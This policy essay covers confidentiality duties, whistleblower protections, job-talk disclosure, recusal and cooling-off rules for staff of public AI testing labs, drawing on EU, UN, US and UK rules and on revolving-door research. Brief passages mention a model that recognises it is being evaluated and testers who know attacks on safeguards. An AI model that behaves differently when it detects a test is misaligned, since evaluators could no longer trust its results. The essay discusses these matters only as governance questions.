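National criminal law may not cover everything a public lab's contracts leave out. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison. But it applies to a person "being an officer or employee of the United States", and uses "is or was" only for private-sector employees assigned to an agency. On a plain reading, a CAISI tester who first reveals a secret a month after leaving may fall outside the Act. Other US trade secret laws apply to anyone, including former officials, but they protect only information that qualifies as a trade secret, and a lab's plans for its next round of tests might not qualify.

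U.S. federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The law governing these agreements forbids disclosure of confidential business information that the company provides. It also lets the laboratory protect results from the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company, which could cover an unreleased evaluation finding. However, the individual researcher usually isn't a party to the agreement, so the laboratory needs a separate one with each researcher that expressly continues after employment.

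In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 clearly covers former civil servants and government contractors. It makes damaging disclosures an offence in a few fields, including defence, intelligence, international relations and crime. A working attack on a model's safeguards might qualify if releasing it would probably lead to offences. A company's training method usually would not, and the Act does not cover someone who uses a secret without disclosing it. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts and created an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power, but an ordinary private employer is not a foreign power. For most of what an AISI tester learns about companies, the duty has to come from her contract and the general law of confidence.

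### When does a former researcher use a secret?

Disclosure is fairly easy to recognize, but use is harder to define. The OPCW's phrase "private advantage" is open to argument. A former inspector who sells a secret clearly gains from it, but one who uses it to do ordinary salaried work better might say that only her employer benefited. The UN's wording on private gain is better in this respect because it includes gains for third parties.

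A total ban on using confidential information goes too far the other way. If a former tester knows a weakness in one company's safeguards and finds the same one in her new employer's model, she should be able to get it fixed. The ITCILO's *Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), a contractors' form from the International Labour Organization's training centre, forbids only use that is prejudicial to or incompatible with the centre's interests, and allows exceptions with written consent. For an AI lab, requiring consent is more useful because the former researcher doesn't have to guess the lab's interests.

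Courts have long distinguished an employer's secrets from an employee's general skill. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a former sales manager set up a competing business selling chickens from vans. The English Court of Appeal held that he could use what he remembered about customers, routes and prices, because this information had become part of his own knowledge and did not amount to a trade secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive likewise preserves employees' freedom to use experience and skills they acquired honestly in the normal course of their work.

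The duty should cover knowledge that depends on a non-public fact about a particular company, model or test, whether or not that knowledge is written down. A tester can memorize an attack that fits in two sentences, and it remains a secret even if she takes no file. A lab's handbook, however, may contain sound statistical advice that any competent researcher would know. Similarly, the duty should not cover a researcher's skill at designing evaluations that a model finds hard to recognize, but it should cover the fact that company A's unreleased model recognized a particular evaluation.

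Failed experiments are the hardest case. Suppose a tester learns at company A that a training method failed, then joins company B, where a colleague proposes the same method. If she argues against it, B avoids the expense A incurred to learn that it fails. American trade secret law can protect such negative knowledge. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work. But a rule that forbade her to act on the knowledge at all would be absurd, because she would have to spend time on a method she expects to fail.

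### A sample clause

The clause below combines the EPO's ban on use with a way to obtain consent and an end date for each kind of information. The lab would attach a schedule drawn from its inventory and a list of protected reports.

> (1) This clause covers non-public information that the researcher learned through work at the lab and that falls within the attached schedule. It covers what the researcher remembers as well as documents, and includes failed results and comparisons between companies. (2) The researcher will not disclose this information to anyone whom the lab has not authorized to receive it, and will not confirm or deny it. (3) The researcher will not use it for anyone's benefit without the lab's written consent. Use includes recommending or opposing a line of work because of it. (4) The researcher may use general skill and experience, and anything learned independently of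 the lab. The researcher need not work on an approach that they expect to fail. If advice would depend on protected information, the researcher will recuse themselves without giving the reason. (5) These duties continue after employment ends. For each item, they stop on the event or date in the schedule, or when the item lawfully becomes public. (6) Nothing here prevents the researcher from making a protected report, taking legal advice, giving evidence that the law requires, or revealing that this clause exists.

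A tester who knows an attack on A's safeguards may join B. Paragraph 2 bars her from describing the attack to her new colleagues, and paragraph 3 bars her from quietly trying it on B's model, even to repair B's safeguards. She can ask the lab for consent, or the lab can warn B itself without revealing where it first found the weakness. Either route takes time, during which B's users remain exposed, so the lab should commit to answering such requests within days.

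The line between skill and secrets is easier to draw. At B she may build automated attacks, design evaluations and train others to do both, but she may not rebuild the lab's unpublished test network or reveal which route through it worked. She may keep using a technique that came out of her work on A's model, but may not reveal or exploit how that model responded to it.

In the case of the failed training method, paragraph 3 forbids her to use A's result to oppose the proposal, but paragraph 4 lets her stay out of the discussion. Keeping A's secret may therefore mean that B repeats A's mistake, but she knows about the mistake only because the lab had access to A. Paragraph 4 also lets her choose another project for herself, partly because nobody could prove why she chose it.

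Stepping aside from a single discussion can reveal as much as refusing to answer a single question. When she arrives, B should therefore agree with her on broad topics she will avoid, and she should avoid all of them equally. This could exclude her from much of the work B hired her to do. Where that is likely, the lab has a case for a cooling-off period and should not rely on the confidentiality clause instead.

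A leak by someone else raises a smaller problem. Under Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations, the duty no longer applies once the information is accessible to the public, whoever released it. The sample clause lifts the duty only after a *lawful* publication, because a former tester who discusses a leak can confirm what was only an anonymous rumour. After a serious leak, the lab can shorten the schedule so that she can discuss whatever no longer needs protection.

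Researchers also want to publish. OPCW staff may never publish anything based on unpublished official information without the Director-General's written approval, and the organization has no deadline for replying. The EU gives its officials better terms under Article 17a. An official who wants to publish on the Union's work gives notice, and the institution has 30 working days to show that publication would seriously harm the Union's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in that time, it is treated as having no objection. A lab could offer former researchers the same procedure, as long as a missed deadline did not release items still on the schedule.

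### Reports of danger that the duty must allow

Suppose a lab tells a company that users can bypass its model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. The company releases the model without a fix, and the lab's managers keep quiet to protect their access. A tester who left last month knows about the danger. A confidentiality duty with no exceptions would forbid her to warn anyone.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex has no exemption for a staff member who wants to warn outsiders. However, the OPCW's confidentiality policy says countries may not mark information as confidential to conceal a breach of the treaty. An AI lab should include the same principle in its access agreements with companies. But it also needs to tell former staff what they may report and to whom.

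The exemption should cover serious danger to the public as well as illegal conduct, since releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. It should also cover cases where the lab suppresses or falsifies findings. A reasonable belief should be enough, because a former employee no longer has access to the evidence that would prove her claim. She should always be free to tell the lab or the affected company what she knows about that company's model. She should also be able to go to the police, a regulator with authority over the danger, or an inspector independent of the lab's management.

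Telling the public is more dangerous, since a detailed warning about a safeguard weakness can also serve as instructions for exploiting it. A confidentiality duty can still reasonably allow public disclosure when the danger is imminent or the official channels have failed, provided that the researcher leaves out the working method. For example, a former tester could reveal that the company released the model with a serious known weakness, but not the prompt that triggers it.

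Staff rules for international bodies only partly meet this standard. Under Articles 22a and 22b of the EU Staff Regulations, officials must report suspected illegal activity that harms the Union's interests, or serious misconduct by officials, to their superiors or the anti-fraud office OLAF. They may later go to the heads of certain EU institutions or to the Ombudsman, usually after giving OLAF or their own institution time to act. The articles do not mention a company's lawful but dangerous product, and they do not list the press as a recipient.

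During the last major reform of these regulations, the MEP Pietikäinen proposed in *2 Amendments of Sirpa PIETIKÄINEN related to 2011/0455(COD)* that Article 17 exempt disclosures that reveal serious breaches or maladministration of EU law. The text in force doesn't contain that exemption. Article 19 is also a problem for witnesses, because officials generally need permission to reveal official information in legal proceedings, even after leaving. They don't need permission in cases before the EU's own Court of Justice.

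The UN's bulletin on protection against retaliation, ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, goes further on outside reports. Despite regulation 1.2(i), it can protect someone who reports misconduct outside the organization when this is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety. The person must also have good reason not to rely on internal channels and may not accept payment for the report. An international AI lab could adapt this rule but would need to extend it to cover dangers in the models it tests as well as misconduct.

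### Do the new whistleblower laws reach public labs?

Much of the recent debate about AI whistleblowers began in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreements forbade employees to reveal that the agreements existed. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from the promise. Because of this episode, the sample clause does not restrict criticism and lets the researcher reveal that the clause exists. A public lab should also have staff sign before their first access, when they can still turn the job down, and should never make pay they have already earned depend on a new promise when they leave.

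California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses part of this problem. The law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to silence or punish certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not staff of a public lab that tests the company's model.

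A tester who moves from a public lab to a company may gain protection under SB 53 for disclosing what she learns in her new job. But the law does not release her from her duty to the lab to stay silent about another company, because the lab is not a frontier developer and her promise to it is not a company rule.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, certain security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. But the bill defines employers in terms of commerce and does not name federal agencies, so CAISI staff could not safely rely on it.

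The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure, they lose protection for going public but can still report to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. British civil servants have comparable protection under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report. The British protection does not apply if the disclosure is a crime, such as an offence under the Official Secrets Act.

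From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers current and former workers in the public and private sectors, so it can protect a former researcher at a member state's national lab. It leaves EU officials' reports about their own institutions to the Staff Regulations, so someone at the AI Office who believes the Office has buried a finding must use Articles 22a to 22c of those regulations. The directive's protection also depends on a breach of EU law, so it may not help someone who reports a dangerous model that complies with the AI Act.

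None of these laws clearly protects staff at an international AI lab outside the EU institutions, and the lab's immunity could keep a retaliation claim out of national courts. Its member states would need to write the exemption into the staff regulations and let an independent body hear complaints from former staff. Every agreement that gives the lab access to a company's models should include the same exemption. Otherwise the lab could permit a report that the agreement forbids, and the company could treat a lawful warning as grounds for withdrawing access.

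## Managing job offers while the researcher still has access

A confidentiality duty governs how a researcher uses what she has learned, but it offers less protection in the weeks before she resigns. During that time, she may be discussing a job with a company while she tests its model and can still open its rivals' files. She could soften a finding or read documents that would help her in the new job, and her managers might not know about the job talks. The lab can restrict her after she leaves, but it can't easily tell which of her last reports to trust.

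### The European Banking Authority case

In 2019 the executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that helps regulate and stress-test banks, accepted a job as head of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME). AFME, whose members are mainly large banks, lobbies the EBA. After a coalition of campaign groups complained, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, reconstructed the events in a May 2020 recommendation.

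| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2019 | A recruitment firm contacts the executive director on AFME's behalf |
| May to July | AFME interviews him while he keeps all his duties |
| 29 July | AFME offers him the job |
| 1 August | He tells the EBA's chairperson |
| 3 to 25 August | He takes annual leave |
| 26 August | He returns and steps back from regulatory and supervisory work |
| 12 September | The EBA's board approves the move, with conditions |
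| 23 September | The EBA ends his access to confidential information |
| 1 November | His paid leave begins |
| 1 February 2020 | He starts at AFME |

During the 15 weeks when the EBA did not know about the talks, he worked on how the EU would apply new international standards for bank capital, took part in an AFME event in Frankfurt and agreed to circulate AFME position papers inside the EBA. The EBA argued that his tasks in those weeks created no risk of a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman replied that an employee who hopes to work for AFME comes to share its interests, at least to some extent. But she did not blame the EBA for failing to act on something it did not know, and she accepted that telling an employer about a job search is sensitive.

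The Ombudsman found maladministration on two other points. One was the EBA's failure to forbid the move. It had instead barred him for two years from lobbying its staff, and for 18 months from helping AFME on topics he had handled. She thought the EBA could not check whether he was privately advising AFME's lobbyists, and that what he knew would influence his decisions there even if he disclosed nothing. By the time she reported, he had started the job and the EBA could no longer withdraw its approval.

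The other criticism was that the European Banking Authority (EBA) took 53 days to end its executive director's access to confidential information after he told the chairperson about his new job. It first drafted a decision on the job, consulted its board and adopted conditions. The EBA accepted the criticism and, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Banking Authority (EBA) handled the move of its former executive director* (2020), adopted a policy of suspending access for staff it knows are moving to the private sector. A lab can avoid a similar delay by letting one person decide on access the same day, separately from the decision on the job.

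### Do hoped-for jobs change how officials work?

The Ombudsman did not find that the executive director had favoured AFME, and one person's conduct would be weak evidence of how officials behave in general. Economists have looked for such favouritism in much larger sets of decisions.

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from American patent examiners, who often leave for the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses just over a million applications to compare how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how the same examiners treated other firms, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group more or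 less at random, so examiners could not simply have picked the strongest ones from firms they liked. Patents granted to future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer, where the examiner might well have applied for jobs. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners may simply avoid annoying firms that could offer them a job one day, which requires no secret bargain.

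Credit-rating analysts show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no inflation for the other firms these analysts rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings and call it modest.

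Career hopes can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securitized debt (loans bundled and sold to investors). She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated.

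To separate the effect of ambition from any preference banks have for talented analysts, Kempf used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. But analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, an earlier version of her study also found that analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year before leaving.

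Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, could likewise show their skill by being strict. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts. About 31% later joined private law firms. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm in the top quarter for SEC defence work, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases.

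On certain measures, however, enforcement by these lawyers was weaker if they worked in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who favoured a future employer's clients by never bringing a case.

### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

None of these studies covers AI testers. The rating analysts are the closest match because some of them rated a bank's products and then joined that bank, while the examiners and SEC lawyers mostly moved to law firms that represent other companies.

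An individual tester probably has less influence over a result than a patent examiner. Supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without checking them closely, whereas a lab can have several people run a test and keep the logs. But someone still decides how many hours to spend on an attack before giving up. If a tester stops early out of bias, the record looks much like that of an honest attempt that failed, and the bias is as hard to detect as it is when the SEC doesn't bring a case.

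AI testers also have few possible employers. If they are lenient toward every firm that might hire them, the leniency could affect almost every model they assess, and competition for researchers would strengthen it. But a tester who finds a flaw that everyone else missed demonstrates the skill that companies pay for. This incentive to be thorough depends on someone being able to check the work. Moody's corrected its ratings over the years, but a dangerous ability that a tester overlooks may not be discovered until after the company has hired her, if ever.

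The patent and SEC results are compatible, because the same person can work hard in general and still be lenient with one company. Kempf argues that a ban on joining only the firms an analyst has recently rated would reduce effort less than a broad ban. It makes sense for an AI lab to let researchers move to industry, but to take them off work involving a company once they start talking to it about a job. Researchers may also hope for a job at a company without declaring it, so the lab needs a further safeguard, such as having a second tester repeat part of each important evaluation.

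### Declaring the talks

A lab could ask staff to report a possible job at the first contact with a company, at the first interview or when they receive an offer. Waiting for the offer is easiest for researchers, since many talks come to nothing, but the lab could then be unaware of the conflict for as long as the EBA was. Reporting every approach would produce a lot of useless paperwork, because researchers cannot stop recruiters from writing to them.

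In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in certain official matters if they are negotiating a job with an organization that has a financial interest in the outcome. Federal ethics rules apply even before negotiations begin. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, employees are seeking employment once they approach an organization about a job or respond to its approach with anything other than a rejection, even if the contact is through a recruiter. For example, a CAISI tester who tells Anthropic's recruiter "maybe next year" has started seeking employment.

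From that point she must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances, according to CustomsMobile's *Recusal while seeking employment*. An evaluation that could delay a model's release would probably count, although the rule was not written with AI tests in mind. A narrow exception covers people who have only sent an unsolicited CV.

A researcher can stay out of work that affects a prospective employer without telling the lab why. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires senior officials who file public financial disclosures to report negotiations in writing within three business days. eCFR's *§ 5601.103 Notice of disqualification when seeking employment* sets a similar deadline for any employee of one agency whose assigned work affects a prospective employer. A public AI lab should also apply its rule to such employees at every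 level, since a junior tester may know more about an unreleased model than the director does.

EU staff rules have no equally precise trigger. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with 'revolving door' cases* (2026), which reviewed 15 agencies, treats the prospect of a job as a financial interest and says that staff might have to disclose negotiations as soon as they begin. The UN goes further and forbids procurement staff to solicit job offers from contractors they have dealt with. A similar ban for AI testers could stop someone on a one-year contract from looking for their next job before the current one ends.

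The most practical rule for a lab is to require staff to tell it within three working days if they approach an AI company about a job, or if they respond to a company's approach with anything but a refusal. This rule would have applied to the EBA's executive director from his first encouraging reply to the recruiter.

The lab must also choose who receives reports of job offers. A line manager knows the researcher's projects and can reassign them quickly, but also influences her pay and promotion and may see the news as disloyalty. An ethics officer is easier to confide in but may not understand what the researcher's work reveals about a company. Some EU agencies encourage staff to talk first to the ethics team, which helps them decide whether to involve the manager.

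Researchers at an AI lab should report job negotiations to the ethics officer, who tells their manager only which work they must leave. In a team of five, the manager will probably guess the reason. The lab should therefore forbid managers to hold reported negotiations against anyone in appraisals or contract renewals, because researchers who expect to suffer for reporting will wait until they have signed with the new employer. A director should report to someone outside the lab, such as the head of the parent department or the chair of the governing board.

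### Assessing overlap and recusing the researcher

After receiving the report, the ethics officer compares the possible job with the researcher's current and recent work, which requires the line manager's help. The Ombudsman considers consulting the manager early essential, because managers are usually best placed to see where the two jobs overlap, but not all of the 15 agencies require it.

The researcher in the earlier example, who tests models from companies A and B and hopes to join B, should leave both evaluations and any report that compares the two. Recusing her only from B's evaluation would prevent a lenient report on B, but she would still have access to A's secrets, which are the ones that would be valuable in her new job. Giving her more work on A instead would increase the risk of a leak. She might also have a reason to be hard on A, because it competes with B.

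The assessment should also cover past work. If she began talking to B in April and reported it in June, a colleague should recheck her work on B's model since April, starting with tests she dropped and attacks she abandoned. US law has required a similar check in finance since 2010. If a former analyst goes to work for a company they helped to rate in the previous year, the rating agency must review those ratings. A lab that learns of a move late could also review the previous year's work, which would include the period when Kempf saw accuracy decline.

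Once a researcher is recused from a project, the lab should name a replacement, remove her from the project's chat channels and meeting invitations, and tell colleagues not to discuss the project with her. If she leads the team, her replacement should not report to her, because her wishes could still influence the result.

Recusal is hardest at the top of an organization, as Matt Clifford's case showed when he briefly tried to chair ARIA while holding a job at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, and its executives dealt with the company without Clifford, using outside lawyers. Nobody alleged that he acted improperly.

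The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Parliament that officials had learned of Clifford's planned move to Anthropic on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, before the appointment became public on 2 September. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months the department set stricter terms. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the terms.

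A research funder can wait two months to take on a new partner, but a public lab has to keep testing a leading company's models even when its director is about to join that company. If the director's conflict of interest affects most of the lab's work, the deputy should take over at once. The lab can then decide whether the director has enough useful work left to stay in the job.

### Withdrawing access and reassigning work

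The Ombudsman recommended that the EBA cut off access to confidential information as soon as it knows that someone is moving to another job. A lab also has to decide what to do earlier, while the researcher is only talking to a company. If it closed all her accounts when she reported a first interview and the talks then failed, she would have lost weeks of work for being honest, and her colleagues would learn not to report their own interviews.

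A lab can withdraw a departing researcher's access in two stages. When she declares that she is in job talks with a company, the lab ends her access to files on that company and its competitors, and to plans for any tests the company will face. When she accepts an offer, or says she intends to, the lab ends her access that same day to everything that is not public, including shared folders and unreleased models. If the talks end without an offer, the lab can restore her access after confirming that they have ended.

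The administrator should also check what the researcher has opened or copied since the job talks began. Large downloads matter most, but a sudden interest in someone else's project matters too. The lab should tell all staff in advance that it makes this check whenever a researcher is in job talks, so that it doesn't come across as an accusation.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) records the notification, the manager's assessment and the final decision in a single file, and its workflow includes steps such as closing access to document systems. This makes it harder for one department to approve a move while another forgets to close the accounts. Withdrawing access early can also help the researcher if her cooling-off period runs from the date of last access.

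She then needs other work, such as testing models whose weights are already public, writing up finished research or training new colleagues in general methods. Routine administration is not always safe. The EBA's executive director was still finalizing the agency's work programme and budget for 2020 after he stepped back from regulatory work. At an AI lab, a work programme could show which tests the lab plans to run and how much it will spend on them.

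If no suitable work remains, the lab can put the researcher on garden leave, as the EBA did for the last three months. The leave strains a small budget but usually lasts only for the notice period.

### The exit interview

Several EU agencies send leavers a reminder of their duties, and ESMA and the European Medicines Agency arrange a meeting with the ethics or compliance team. An AI lab needs such a meeting because some of its questions are hard to answer well on a form. The ethics officer should go through the inventory with the researcher and confirm the date she last had access.

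The officer should also ask what she said in her job interviews. A company that hires evaluators will ask about their recent work, and a candidate who wants to impress may describe an unpublished result without noticing. It is better to prevent this by giving her, when she first declares the talks, a short list of published work she can discuss freely. If she did reveal something confidential, the lab needs to know before she leaves so that it can warn the company whose information it was.

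The European Chemicals Agency gives some leavers a list of the cases they handled, so they know which cases a ban covers. A public lab can do the same with models and projects, but the list should use codenames and leave out findings, since the new employer may see it. The lab should also give the researcher a named contact who can tell her whether a task is allowed. If the lab intends to restrict her new job, it should show her the draft decision and let her object before it becomes final, which not all the agencies did.

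### Shares in AI companies

A tester who owns part of a company has a reason to favour it even if she never wants to work there. 18 U.S.C. 208 covers this as well, and it counts shares owned by a spouse or minor child. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) allows some exemptions and waivers, but its exemption for small holdings applies to publicly traded shares, so it would not help someone with stock in an unlisted company.

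Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, held stakes in AI companies when he became the first chair of what is now the AI Security Institute in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four holdings directly within the institute's field: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He divested the first three, as well as a stake in the AI company Faculty, which the department had not considered in scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI.

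Unusually, the sale price was based on what the shares were worth when he became chair, even though he sold them later. If a stake was worth £100,000 on the day of his appointment and £300,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000. This prevented him from profiting from anything that happened after his appointment, including the institute's own decisions.

Hogarth kept his role at the investment firm Plural. He agreed not to take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, to stay out of government purchasing from companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass non-public information to outside interests. The department largely has to trust him to keep these promises, since it cannot easily see what happens inside an investment firm.

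A researcher who comes to a public lab from an AI company may find it much harder to sell her shares in that company. Most of her savings may be in the stock, which she may not be free to sell, and selling at a price fixed on her first day could cost her more than the lab will ever pay her. The lab can let her keep the shares and recuse her from work on that company's models, but then it loses her help on the systems she understands best. The lab should settle this before she starts, while either side can still withdraw.

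A job offer can create a conflict of interest because companies often pay partly in shares. If a company has promised a researcher stock, a favorable report on its model could raise the value of her future pay. When the researcher declares the talks, the ethics officer should therefore ask about shares and keep her off evaluations of that company's models until she has turned the offer down.

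## Cooling-off rules in international organizations

Recusal protects a lab's work only while the researcher is on staff. After she leaves, the lab can only delay her new job or limit what she does in it. International organizations have written such rules mainly for staff who handle procurement or supervise companies. An AI evaluator usually does neither, so a new lab has to choose carefully which rules to copy.

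### The UN rule for staff who buy things

The UN's cooling-off rule followed a series of procurement scandals. In early 2006 a senior UN official said that investigators had about 200 procurement inquiries open, according to UN News' *Annan puts in place ‘unprecedented’ employment restrictions for UN procurement staff*. Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed the rule in December 2006, and it took effect on 1 January 2007.

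The United Nations' 2006 bulletin *Post-employment restrictions* (ST/SGB/2006/15) applies only to staff who had "personal, significant and substantive involvement" in any of 13 procurement activities. These include drafting specifications, identifying possible vendors, evaluating bids, signing contracts, reviewing a vendor's performance and auditing the process. The bulletin therefore covers an engineer who only wrote the specification as well as the official who signed the contract.

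UN staff who were personally involved in procurement with a vendor during their last three years of service may not seek or accept a job with it for one year after leaving. They also may not accept any other payment or financial benefit from it, so they cannot join as consultants. The ban also covers companies that are only seeking UN business.

For two years they may not contact UN staff on behalf of anyone else about particular procurement matters that were under their official responsibility in those three years. The ban therefore covers managers who were responsible for a matter but never worked on it themselves. It restricts only contact with the UN, so a former official could work on the same matter inside the company while a colleague communicated with UN staff.

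If an international AI lab adopted the bulletin unchanged, an employee who helped choose Google as the lab's cloud-computing supplier could not join Google for a year after leaving, even if they had never worked with a Google model. An employee who spent three years breaking the safeguards on Google's unreleased models, under an access agreement that involved no purchase, could start at Google the day after leaving.

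The bulletin would not cover a tester who carries out an ordinary safety evaluation. A lawyer might argue that the tester was "reviewing contractor or vendor performance", but this would be hard to establish because the phrase concerns how well a vendor carries out a contract, and a company that gives free access for testing has not sold anything. The bulletin would cover a tester who compared several models so that the UN could decide which one to license.

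The lab could keep the bulletin's structure and write a new list of activities, such as running an evaluation, drafting its report or reading a company's internal data. It should be more careful with the three-year look-back, under which a buyer who dealt with a vendor 35 months before leaving is still barred from joining that vendor for a year after leaving. A similar ban for AI testers could protect a training secret that was almost four years old.

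The UN does not appear to have amended the bulletin. The UN library record shows no amendment or replacement, and a UN inspector described the same one-year and two-year limits in 2017.

### Two-year bans at UNICEF and the IAEA

That inspector worked for the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews organizations across the UN system. *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest* (Sukayri, 2017) found longer bans at two of them. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, requires procurement staff to wait two years before joining one of its suppliers. The rule appears in UNICEF's code of conduct for supply staff and in its standard supplier contract. It does not appear in the human resources manual or the employment contract template, so a supplier is more likely than a new employee to read about it before signing.

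The IAEA has a rule more relevant to technical staff. Vendors that operate in the same technical area as a former IAEA employee may not hire that person for two years after they leave. Former staff who start a company must also wait two years before bidding for the agency's contracts. The rule is meant to prevent any one company from gaining a competitive advantage, which AI developers also fear when a tester joins a rival.

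The IAEA rule would fit a public AI lab poorly because it depends on whether the new employer is a vendor. If the lab bought nothing from AI companies, the rule would restrict nobody. If it bought ordinary access to every leading company's models, all of those companies would be vendors in the same technical area, and even a researcher who had seen no secrets could be barred from working for any of them for two years.

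Cooling-off rules may not cover people on non-staff contracts. Sukayri mentions a former consultant to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) who went to work for one of its vendors. This broke no rule, because WIPO's staff rules did not apply to consultants.

Some organizations also restrict moves by the diplomats who oversee them. UNESCO makes members of its governing body wait 24 months before joining its staff, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires a 12-month wait for moves in either direction. An international AI lab would need to consider a similar rule, since a government delegate on its board might read unreleased findings and later apply for a job at the lab.

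### Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations

EU post-employment rules apply whether or not the person handled purchasing. Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former staff must tell their institution about any job, paid or unpaid, that they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions.

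The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* (2018) sets out how the Commission applies the article. It covers officials, temporary staff and contract staff, so it applies to the evaluators on one-year contracts at the AI Office. It excludes special advisers, and a separate decision governs experts on loan from national governments. Former staff must report a new job even if it is unrelated to their old work, but they do not have to report a move to another EU institution or certain unpaid private activities, such as charity work.

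For 12 months after leaving, senior officials (directors and directors-general) also may not, in principle, lobby their former institution for an employer or client on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. The head of a large evaluation department might qualify as senior, but the people who run the tests would not. EU bodies can also ban junior staff from lobbying, but they have to justify each ban.

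The European Ombudsman described the Commission's procedure in April 2026. For an AI Office tester it would work as follows:

1. She sends a form about the new job to the Commission's human resources department at least 30 working days, or about six weeks, before she wants to start. On the form she declares that she followed the conflict-of-interest rules while she negotiated the job.
2. Human resources asks every department where she worked in the last three years to describe her tasks. Her direct superior gives a reasoned opinion on whether the job would conflict with the Commission's interests. For senior staff, the responsible commissioner's private office gives an opinion too.
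3. Human resources drafts a decision and asks the Commission's Secretariat-General and Legal Service to comment.
4. It sends the draft and all the opinions to the Joint Committee, on which both management and staff have members.
5. If the draft forbids or restricts the job, she can comment on it before it becomes final.
6. Human resources adopts the decision and informs her.

The Commission has 30 working days from a departing researcher's notification to complete its review. If it misses the deadline, the new job is treated as approved and the researcher may start. An incomplete form pauses the deadline until the researcher supplies the missing information.

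Automatic acceptance is fair to the researcher, who cannot keep a company waiting indefinitely, but it's risky for a new office with many short contracts. If many contracts end in the same month, the office might have to assess dozens of notifications at once, and any it doesn't finish in time are approved automatically. The researcher's superior also has to explain in writing what she knows and why it matters to the new employer, which will be hard to do within six weeks unless the lab already has an inventory.

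The form may contain little information about the work itself. Some EU agencies ask for the formal job description or the vacancy notice, which helps when a bank hires a head of compliance. But AI companies often hire under broad titles such as "member of technical staff", and the new employee may not know her first project until she arrives. The lab would have to ask the company which models and teams she will work on, and whether it expects to reassign her.

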